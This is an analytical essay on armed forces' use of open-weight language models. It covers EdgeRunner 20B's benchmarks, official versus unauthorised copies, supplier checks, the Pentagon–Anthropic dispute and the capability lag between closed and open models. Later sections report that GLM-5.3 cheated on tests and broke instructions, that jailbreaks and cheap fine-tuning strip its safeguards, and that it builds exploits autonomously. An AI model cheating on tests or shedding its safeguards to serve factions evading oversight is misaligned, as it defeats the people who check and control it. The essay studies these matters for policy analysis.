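Armed forces have operational and security reasons to want small models on disconnected machines. FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for the US company EdgeRunner AI, point out that an enemy can destroy a data centre or cut the link to it, and that security rules keep classified data off public networks even in peacetime. According to Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller*, Dan Tadross, head of public sector at Scale AI, told Defense One that he would not be able to radio back to the mainland in a war against an enemy skilled in electronic warfare, and suggested using a smaller model on a laptop. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a summary of a WIRED article, reports that the US military and its contractors see these models as a way to get secure, offline systems that they can customise.

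EdgeRunner 20B, published in October 2025, tests that idea. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. It produced the records automatically with language models. One summarised each document, another used the summary as context to write questions and answers about each part, and a third approved, corrected or discarded each pair.

The company then compared its model with GPT-5 on four sets of questions, each with a reference answer based on official doctrine:

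- Combat arms: 180 questions, mainly about infantry work.
- Combat medic: 446 questions.
- Cyber: 142 questions on topics such as incident response, mission planning and threat intelligence.
- Mil-bench-5k: 5,000 questions on general military knowledge, from Army, Joint Staff, Defense Department and logistics publications.

A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions and answers from scratch. The other sets were partly AI-generated, and three Army officers checked them. Another language model, Atla Selene 1, compared each response with the reference answer and graded it correct, partly correct or incorrect.

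Both models can reason for a shorter or longer time before answering, and the company tested each at three settings. It declared a win or a loss when the p-value was below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were really equally good. Anything else counted as a tie. These are EdgeRunner 20B's results against GPT-5 at the same setting, with p-values in brackets:

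| Reasoning | Combat arms | Combat medic | Cyber | Mil-bench-5k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tie (0.752) | Tie (0.574) | Tie (0.512) | Loss (0.002) |
| Medium | Tie (0.102) | Tie (0.082) | Tie (0.420) | Win (0.003) |
| High | Win (0.023) | Loss (0.002) | Tie (0.805) | Win (0.005) |

That makes three wins, seven ties and two losses. Fine-tuning also did little damage to the model's general abilities. In 18 comparisons with the original gpt-oss-20b on public tests of science, mathematics, instruction following and similar skills, the fine-tuned model was significantly worse in only one, school mathematics at the low setting.

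### How much the EdgeRunner result proves

The ties are poor evidence of the parity with GPT-5 that FitzGerald and colleagues report, because a test with few questions can miss a real difference. At medium reasoning on the cyber set, EdgeRunner 20B's error was 39% higher than GPT-5's, but this counted as a tie because the standard error was 56 points. Judging by the width of the error bars, GPT-5 probably got ten or fewer of the 142 questions wrong, so two or three answers could account for the whole gap. On the combat medic set at the same setting, EdgeRunner 20B's error was 32% higher, which also counted as a tie. To show parity, the company would have had to decide in advance how large a gap it could tolerate and then collect enough questions to rule out a larger one.

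The wins are also fragile, because any of the twelve comparisons could look significant by chance. A strict correction divides the 0.05 threshold by twelve, to about 0.004, and leaves one win and two losses. The remaining win is on the 5,000 questions, where the error bars are narrow. It is probably real but small, at about 5% less error than GPT-5.

The training and test questions may also be too closely related. The company used versions of the same automatic process to write its training records and to help build three of the four tests. It removed questions and answers whose wording overlapped heavily, but two differently worded questions about the same paragraph of a manual could still have appeared, one in the training data and the other in a test. GPT-5 had no such preparation and had to answer without the manuals. An officer using GPT-5 would probably give it the relevant document,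 and EdgeRunner's own product looks up documents too. On the cyber set, the only test a person wrote from scratch, EdgeRunner 20B did not win at any setting.

Outsiders cannot easily settle these doubts. The company keeps the questions secret for national security reasons and publishes only errors relative to GPT-5, not the underlying scores. But it invites US service members and civil servants to request an audit. An audit could also check the grading model, which would favour models trained on doctrine if it rewarded doctrinal phrasing.

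The experiment still shows that a 20-billion-parameter model that fits on a laptop can learn a large amount of military doctrine and answer questions about it roughly as well as one of the best closed models of 2025 could without the manuals. This is a bigger improvement than it may appear, because small models are bad at remembering facts. EMARKETER cites a test in which the original gpt-oss-20b made things up in response to 53% of questions, compared with 16% for OpenAI's older o1. But none of the four tests measures whether the model could plan an operation, which is much more demanding than answering a question about how to clear a building. The model would have to work from incomplete reports, keep track of many units for hours and change the plan when something went wrong.

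GPT-5 is also no longer the standard to match. Amazon's comparison includes GPT-5.5, which it already classes as the previous generation. On a test of long software tasks done at the command line, GPT-5.5 scored 13, GPT-6 Astra 58 and Claude Fable 5.2 65. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, the same models scored 7, 45 and 73. Amazon ran many of these tests itself, but the gaps are too wide for that to explain them. On some shorter tasks, the models' scores are close. An officer using a model as good as GPT-5 would lose little when looking up doctrine, but a great deal when using an agent to run a complicated job for a day.

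### Staff, data and connections

Adapting a model takes more computing power than running it. During training, the machine has to store each weight, its latest correction, and running averages of earlier corrections. A common method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 320 GB for a model with 20 billion parameters, which is 32 times what the finished model needs at 4 bits. EdgeRunner trained on a cluster of servers. Other methods need less memory because they train a small set of additional weights and leave the rest unchanged. A unit could also rent machines for training and then run the finished model on a laptop.

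Training also takes skill. FitzGerald and colleagues made more than 40 full training runs. Three of the runs they report differed only in the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights. On the combat arms questions, the run with the lowest rate made 35% more errors than the final model. The run at five times that rate made 163% more, and the run at ten times made 515% more. Adding written-out reasoning to the training records also made the results worse. An inexperienced officer could easily end up with a model worse than the free model they started with, and might not notice without a good set of test questions. The paper has 20 authors. An armed force would have little trouble finding that many engineers, but a secret faction would have to trust every one it recruited.

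Many units could skip training the model, because a modern model can read a manual supplied as a file, and a larger open-weight model may already know enough. The second premise of the argument is largely true for staff work such as summarising reports, drafting orders and checking a plan against doctrine. An infantry company can do some of this work on laptops it already has. A brigade headquarters with a generator and a competent technician could run a trillion-parameter model for a few people on linked desktop computers, or for a dozen or so on a server. Only a large organisation with a data centre, such as a service headquarters, a defence ministry or a cloud company, could run thousands of capable agents at once.

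Most units would still lack current information. EdgeRunner trained on doctrine, which changes slowly and is easy to copy, but an operation depends on where people, aircraft and ammunition are today. David Wiltse, chief data and AI officer of US European Command, told Defense One that most of the data his command needs comes from outside it, including from intelligence agencies and the individual services. Nextgov reports that the command went from about three authoritative sources to about 200 live ones over eight to ten months, with support from a military-wide programme and the contractor Palantir. The command also set up a cell to coordinate data, computers and people with its international partners.

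Even data that a unit can access may be of little use to a model. Tadross, who had worked on the problem as a Marine, described records that were scattered across databases, contained errors and lacked context. A database might show that an aircraft had changed course, but the reason was in a chat system that nobody was collecting data from. A colonel with a downloaded model and no access to these systems would have to enter the positions of friendly units by hand, or get them from a network account that someone else could monitor and close.

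## Official copies and unauthorised copies inside armed forces

A colonel who runs a downloaded model may be following orders, saving time or planning a coup. The file and the laptop could be identical in all three cases, and people who argue that open weights defeat a quorum tend to treat them as one. An official copy is one that the chain of command has approved. An unregistered copy is one that a unit or an individual runs without telling whoever is supposed to know, usually to get ordinary work done. A factional copy is one people run to act against the chain of command. There is plenty of public evidence of official copies and a little of unregistered ones, but no factional copy is publicly known.

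A defence ministry that runs an official copy of an open-weight model on its own server can still control how it is used. The ministry decides who may log in, keeps the logs and can require three signatures before the model does anything of consequence. An army's use of open weights is therefore not evidence that it has given up on approvals.

### The American agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks for secret data (Impact Level 6) and the most highly classified systems (semi-officially called Impact Level 7). According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*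 (2026), some of the companies were still settling the details of their contracts on the day of the announcement.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that the suppliers included both proprietary model companies and open source, "which is a new effort here at the department". He did not say which open-source companies he meant, but Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, set out to build open-weight models. The American military has used Llama since 2024, so Michael probably meant that the department as a whole had not previously arranged for open models on classified networks.

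The public could not yet examine what the Pentagon was buying from Reflection, because the company had not publicly released a model. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 6 July to ask why the department had chosen such a company. She also requested the contract language agreed with all eight companies, and asked whether the terms differed and what safeguards they contained on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department had by then published almost nothing about the terms, so outsiders could not tell which suppliers might refuse a use, or whether any agreement required more than one official to approve anything.

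Official use of AI on unclassified systems has spread quickly. GenAI.mil, the department's own platform, opened in December 2025, and 1.3 million staff had used it by the May announcement. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that the total was more than 1.7 million, out of a workforce of over 3 million, when the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August.

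### Chinese procurement notices

The evidence from China comes mainly from purchasing records. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation drew on notices from the Chinese army, the PLA. The table follows *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. The Beijing developer Zhipu makes the GLM models, and Alibaba makes the Qwen models.

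| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models on a military office network, open to local adaptation | GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Models on an internal network with no internet access, to develop software and AI agents | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | A local model to help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
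| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, with support for "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek |

These notices show what the PLA intended to buy, but not whether suppliers delivered working systems. The May notice was only a request for comments, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The committees' Republican chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, which gave them a reason to pick the most alarming notices.

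The notices are still better evidence of official copies than ChatBIT, which was a research project. Someone in the PLA wrote each specification, and several required the model to run on the army's own network. An army that wants an isolated system has an obvious reason to choose open weights, regardless of its view of quorums. In its account, IANS does not say who would have to approve an order sent through the command system, or whether one person could approve it alone.

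The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. According to IANS, the committees inferred with "moderate confidence" that the unit and the company had a working link, but did not describe the conversations. If the link is real, the PLA may have wanted help from Zhipu's engineers even though it could download the company's weights for free.

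### Unregistered copies

In the best-documented case of unapproved AI use by American military staff, Pentagon employees used the website of the Chinese company DeepSeek's new chatbot on their work computers for at least two days in January 2025. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, then moved to block it. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek’s Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025) cites an unnamed defence official and another unnamed person familiar with the matter. Budd (2025), a Republican senator, then asked the department how many employees had connected to Chinese servers and whether the app had been removed from every device. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) confirms that the Pentagon banned the chatbot after discovering the use, and adds that the Navy banned it too.

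The agency could cut the employees off because their questions had to cross its network to reach DeepSeek. A model running on a laptop sends no such traffic, so blocking a website would not affect it. The closest public evidence of a local copy is the headline of Sohail's *DeepSeek's Chatbot Was Being Used By Pentagon Employees*, which says an "early version" had been "downloaded since fall 2024". That could refer to weights, other code or an app, and it does not prove that anyone ran a model, so it is very weak evidence that American units run unregistered copies.

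The other evidence concerns unapproved AI tools in general. In June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned that "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without authorisation, could leak data. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess the security risks of both authorised and unauthorised AI software, according to NOTUS. Officials and legislators evidently think the problem is real, but neither the warning nor the order gives figures for unauthorised use. A commentary in Small Wars Journal describes leaders across the US armed forces using ChatGPT and similar models to write evaluations, awards and memos. It relies on "a quick Google search", and some of that writing may have been done with approved tools.

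The motive for using unauthorised copies is easier to establish. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who pays for Claude privately and says it does in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. The official complained that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. The Pentagon had counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by May, so perhaps the tools had reached only some staff. It is unclear whether the official was doing government work at home or only comparing speeds. Either way, a twelvefold difference is a strong temptation to use outside tools. A conscientious officer might even prefer a downloaded model to a commercial service, because sensitive text would stay on the laptop.

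Administrators could find such a copy fairly easily on a work computer they control, where they can search for very large files and block programs they have not approved. They can't do this on a personal laptop, and purchase records would not help because the weights are free. The House committees had the same difficulty with private companies. When the committees asked, Airbnb said it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support, and both Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese model developer or made a commercial agreement with one. According to the report published by the House Homeland Security Committee, much American use of these models is hard to track, partly because someone can download a model once, rename it and build it into another product.

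An armed force has far more power over its own members than Congress has over Airbnb, but it still needs people to look for unauthorised copies. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that Congress's auditors found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. Searching laptops might well be another office's job, but the vacancies suggest that oversight was a lower priority than adoption.

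### No known factional copy

Nobody has publicly documented a faction in any armed force using an AI model against its own chain of command. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because plotters hide their tools, coups are rare, and open models capable of long, complicated jobs are recent. But failed coups often lead to trials, and prosecutors search the plotters' phones and computers, so if the practice became common, some cases would probably become public.

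The closest parallel in the House committees' report is a criminal breach of several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, powered by a DeepSeek model. The case is evidence that people acting unlawfully will use open models when it suits them. It is much weaker evidence of what soldiers would do, because they would risk a charge of mutiny and need other people's cooperation for most of what a coup requires.

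Unregistered copies make factional ones harder to detect because the two look the same from outside. If hundreds of officers run their own models to write evaluations and their superiors tolerate it, one more copy on a plotter's laptop will attract no attention. A force that wanted to find the plotter's copy would first have to reduce the number of harmless ones. The example of the official who pays for Claude suggests that providing good approved tools would help, because staff would have less reason to find their own.

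### Checks that a supplier can keep

Using a closed model involves an outsider, but how much that outsider can do depends on where the model runs. The Anthropic litigation made this unusually clear. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users that the Pentagon had used through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. The middle column of the table is based on that description.

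| Check | Closed model on the supplier's own servers | Claude Gov on partners' platforms | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The supplier can train them in and add live filters | Training still shapes behaviour, but the monitor cannot intervene | The user can remove them |
| Contract terms | The supplier can look for breaches | The terms bind the customer, but the supplier cannot see how the customer uses the model | At most a licence, which the developer can rarely enforce |
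| Logs | The supplier can read them | The supplier cannot see the monitor's risk scores | Only the person running the model can keep or read them |
| Withdrawal | The supplier can close the account | The supplier can end the relationship, but has no back door into the deployed model | The developer can withhold only support and future models |

Anthropic kept Claude's weights private but still lost most of its ability to see how the Pentagon used the model. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans was, in the order's words, "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had used Claude Gov for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else. Replacing such a model with an open-weight one would mainly remove the trained refusals, a contractual promise and some leverage over the next version, which are fewer checks than the word "closed"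 suggests.

OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud. It says it also controls its own safety systems and can use them to enforce the agreement's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. NOTUS points out that the Pentagon did not say whether the same restrictions apply to the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.

Of these checks, only refusals can stop an officer at the moment of asking, and the Pentagon has tried to reduce them. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) obtained a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was a draft, that it had rejected the clause and that the signed agreement did not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later asked Biddle to disregard the confirmation.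 Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the clause, and OpenAI was able to reject it. Users of an open-weight model do not need the developer's agreement to remove its safeguards, which the House Homeland Security Committee estimates would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

An armed force that runs an open-weight model on an official server loses the supplier's checks but can replace some of them. It can keep its own logs, suspend accounts and require a quorum to approve the use of sensitive functions. These checks are only as independent as the officials who run them. An unauthorised copy on a plotter's laptop would have neither the supplier's checks nor the armed force's.

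### How the Pentagon left Claude

The dispute with Anthropic is the main test so far of how much effect a supplier's objection has. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth said that the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a supply chain risk and barring it from defence work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

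After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. Two courts later reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

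The Pentagon stopped using Claude, but Anthropic never withdrew it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. On 10 September, a little over six months after Trump's order, Michael estimated that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Claude. All the work on Maven, a targeting and intelligence system supplied by the contractor Palantir, had moved months earlier. Vincent also reports Michael's view that relying on one model had been a mistake, whichever company made it. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, though he was defending his own department's decision.

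A sudden loss of Claude would have hurt the Pentagon in February but would have mattered far less by September, mainly because the department had signed up other closed suppliers that can replace one another if one objects. Open weights protect the department more, because it would keep a model it had already downloaded even if every supplier objected at once.

Refusing was also expensive for Anthropic, which says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Another company considering a similar limit would have to expect the same treatment, unless its model was too useful to lose. Anthropic itself may have been a partial exception, because the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model while the administration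 was trying to ban the company from government work.

### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Some people see the loss of the supplier's checks as the main attraction of open weights. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic "does not arise when the government controls the weights". Such a government can run the model on a disconnected network, fine-tune it on secret data and ignore later changes to the developer's policy. Grogan thinks the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's discretion than to its particular limits, since the department accepted similar limits from OpenAI a day after rejecting Anthropic's.

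The claim is right about a model that the government already has under a permissive licence, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but it is too strong as a general rule. Llama has a usage policy, and Meta had to make an exception to it for American defence work, although Grogan writes that open-weight models have no usage policy to override. The conflict could also return if the government wanted a better model and the developer declined to publish it. Anthropic set one of its limits on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Controlling the weights would not have addressed that concern, and would have left the Pentagon with no supplier able to insist on the limit.

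Grogan objects to the supplier's veto because nobody can hold the supplier to account for it. A closed developer enforces its own rules through weights that outsiders cannot inspect. An electricity company may not cut off a defence contractor because it disapproves of the contractor's products, and Grogan sees no reason to treat an AI company differently. The appeals court's majority took a related view, holding that it was for the President and the Secretary of War to balance the risks. It also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an over-restricted model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

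Much of this is persuasive. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a company can abandon a principle under commercial pressure as easily as it adopted it. The fear of a sudden shutdown has less support. Stanciuc reports that the appeals court noted Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. But the incident that the government's lawyers kept raising in California was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem and could not access a model deployed on a national security system.

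A quorum is useful because some part of the government, possibly its head, might have unlawful purposes. Grogan overlooks this risk by treating the government as a single user with lawful purposes. Giving the government the weights removes an outside check on that person without settling who inside the government should provide one instead. Five named officials would be more accountable than a company, since a legislature can question them and a court can try them. But a president could dismiss them in an afternoon, whereas the Pentagon took more than six months to replace Anthropic.

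## The delay before closed-model abilities become freely available

Open-weight models often catch up with the best closed ones in less time than the Pentagon took to move most of its classified work off Claude, which was more than six months. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it at two to eight months. This lag bears on the third premise of the argument, that a free copy is good enough for the work a quorum is meant to restrict. A short lag does not prove the premise, because a downloaded model might do a job well and still lose to an opponent's better model.

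### How researchers measure the lag

Most estimates of the delay come from giving many models the same tests, finding a closed model that scored about as well as a given open one, and counting the months between their release dates. If a closed model released in January scored 50 and the first open model to score 50 came out in May, the delay is four months.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines several tests into one index. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that applies the same index to 324 open models, shows the lag falling from almost ten months for DeepSeek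 V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by the middle of 2026.

The research group Epoch AI has one index for general ability and another for cybersecurity. Its *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 result in which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 led the open models on the cyber index, matching the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On the general index, Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. The average gap in scores was eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

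*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, with earlier closed ones. Part of the comparison uses 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography, breaking into websites and working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task.

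AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into and move through without help. One of them, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the range, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of six to ten months.

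### Why the figures differ

A model's lag can vary by test. The table also includes results from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

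| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber range | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | About 8 months | About 6 months |

The two governments' results agree closely where they tested the same thing. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, which implies a delay of four months, the same as AISI found on its short tasks.

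Estimates of the lag probably differ partly because developers can see some tests in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were eight to ten months behind on eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on nine public ones. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a public test, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score more than its ability. Closed developers can do this too, so the difference suggests that open developers do it more or benefit more from it. The post's figures may be out of date, but they are a reason to distrust the shortest estimates of the lag.

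Open models also seem to fall further behind on long jobs. AISI treats its results from cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of its plan. If models stall because they lose track, the longer lag would also apply to military work that doesn't involve hacking, such as running a supply operation for several days.

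The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows from the day an open model comes out until a better one appears. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index when Zhipu released it in June. If nobody had published a better open model by mid-August, the lag would have grown to more than five months.

Raschka's figure measures the lag from the day the public could use each closed model. A government may get a model sooner, as the National Security Agency reportedly did with Anthropic's Mythos. If an armed force starts using a closed model two months before the public can, plotters who rely on free models are two months further behind than the figure suggests. However, plotters can choose the best free model from any country. They could use Kimi, for example, even if an American officer had to use Ergo for official business.

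None of these tests measures the abilities that a quorum for military AI would mainly exist to restrict. AISI says its results support no conclusions about abilities other than cyber. Even its cyber ranges are easier to attack than a well-run military network, because they have no active defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. However, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so its results slightly understate what those models can do. The lag between closed and open models in planning a military operation, or in running a ministry after its staff have refused to work, remains unknown.

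### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

The most serious evidence that free models are good enough concerns GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced on 14 August 2026 under its international name, Z.ai. The House committees' report on Chinese models cites two assessments of GLM-5.3, one by CAISI and one by Anthropic.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had considered too dangerous for general release in April and had given only to trusted defenders. The danger was Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to take control of it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into the components of an exploit and then combine those components into a complete attack.

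Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026), in the Spanish-language blog post *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12% and 14%, a gap that chance could easily produce. Zhipu published the weights about two weeks after the announcement, so anyone could download a model with this ability between four and five months after Anthropic had judged such a model too dangerous to release.

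Anthropic sells closed models and gains if governments come to fear free ones, so its comparison needs support from elsewhere. Other testers have confirmed part of it:

- On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, as Fasano and colleagues and the House Homeland Security Committee both report.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
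- The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks with several stages each, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones.
- Epoch AI gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases of Firefox, the model worked out from the fixes how to attack the unrepaired browser and wrote exploits that needed only one click from the victim. They cost roughly $1,000 each.

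These results show that GLM-5.3 can carry out real attacks, but not that it equals Mythos Preview across all cyber work. If Epoch's gap of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, it reaches January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. GLM-5.3 may therefore have matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit test while still trailing it on a broader measure.

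Anthropic had also moved on by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. Zhipu's own tests, which eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports, compare it with the newer Mythos 5:

| Test | Ability | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

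The chairmen of the two House committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. This is fair if they mean that a dangerous ability became freely available in under six months. But the best American models were still ahead. Mythos 5 completed almost twice as many attack tasks as GLM-5.3.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular also found that the model repeatedly broke its instructions and sometimes cheated to get the right answer in tests separate from the simulated attacks. Scores on other benchmarks may therefore overstate its skill. Disobedience would also worry a plotter, because an agent that ignored an instruction to stay quiet could expose the plan.

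Fasano and colleagues emphasise how weak GLM-5.3's safeguards are. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. This weakness matters for casual criminals who use the model through a website, but hardly at all for a faction with its own copy.

By 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, sees this as weakening the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but investigators often take months to identify an attacker and may never learn which model the attacker used.

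### Doing the job and beating an opponent

A free model reaches an absolute threshold when it can do a particular task well enough, even if closed models are much better. A relative lead is the advantage of having a better model than someone else. The lag delays public access to an ability only until a free model crosses the threshold, after which anyone can have it permanently. A relative lead, however, can last as long as closed developers stay ahead.

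Most staff work only requires a model to reach a certain level of ability, so an officer who wants a report summarised gains little from having a better model than the government's. The same is true of some of the uses that a quorum might be most needed to stop. A security service that wants to search a million private messages for people organising a protest needs only a model that reads competently, even if someone else has a better one.

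A lead in model capability matters when the other side can respond. If a faction uses a model to search a network for flaws while the government uses its own to find and repair them, the side with the faster and more thorough model will usually win. The same is true when two sides plan against each other, or when one tries to deceive an analyst who uses a model to check for deception. In these contests, the government's better model remains valuable even though the faction's model would have been the best in the world six months earlier.

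The Firefox exploits depend on both. GLM-5.3 only had to write a working exploit before the repair reached users, and it could. If the government used a better model to find the flaws earlier and sent out repairs at once, there would be nothing left to exploit. Reaching the threshold is enough to attack an organisation that repairs its software slowly, as many armed forces probably do.

One can roughly convert the lag into a lead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures cyber tasks by their length and tracks the longest that the best models can complete alone. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the best closed and open models improve at the same rate and the lag is *L* months, then

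lead = 2^(*L* ÷ 4.7)

If the lag is four months, the government's model can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as the free model can, and if it is seven months, 2.8 times as long. If the government's model could complete a ten-hour task alone, the free one could complete a task of between three and a half and five and a half hours.

The lead can grow even when the lag shortens. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, so a lag of six to ten months implied a lead of a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. By 2026 the lag had narrowed to four to seven months, but faster progress meant the lead was a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. The two estimates of the doubling time cover overlapping periods, so some of the apparent acceleration may be better measurement. Still, these figures show no sign that the government's advantage in cyber contests is disappearing. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved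 faster than either trend, and AISI does not know whether open models will make the same jump.

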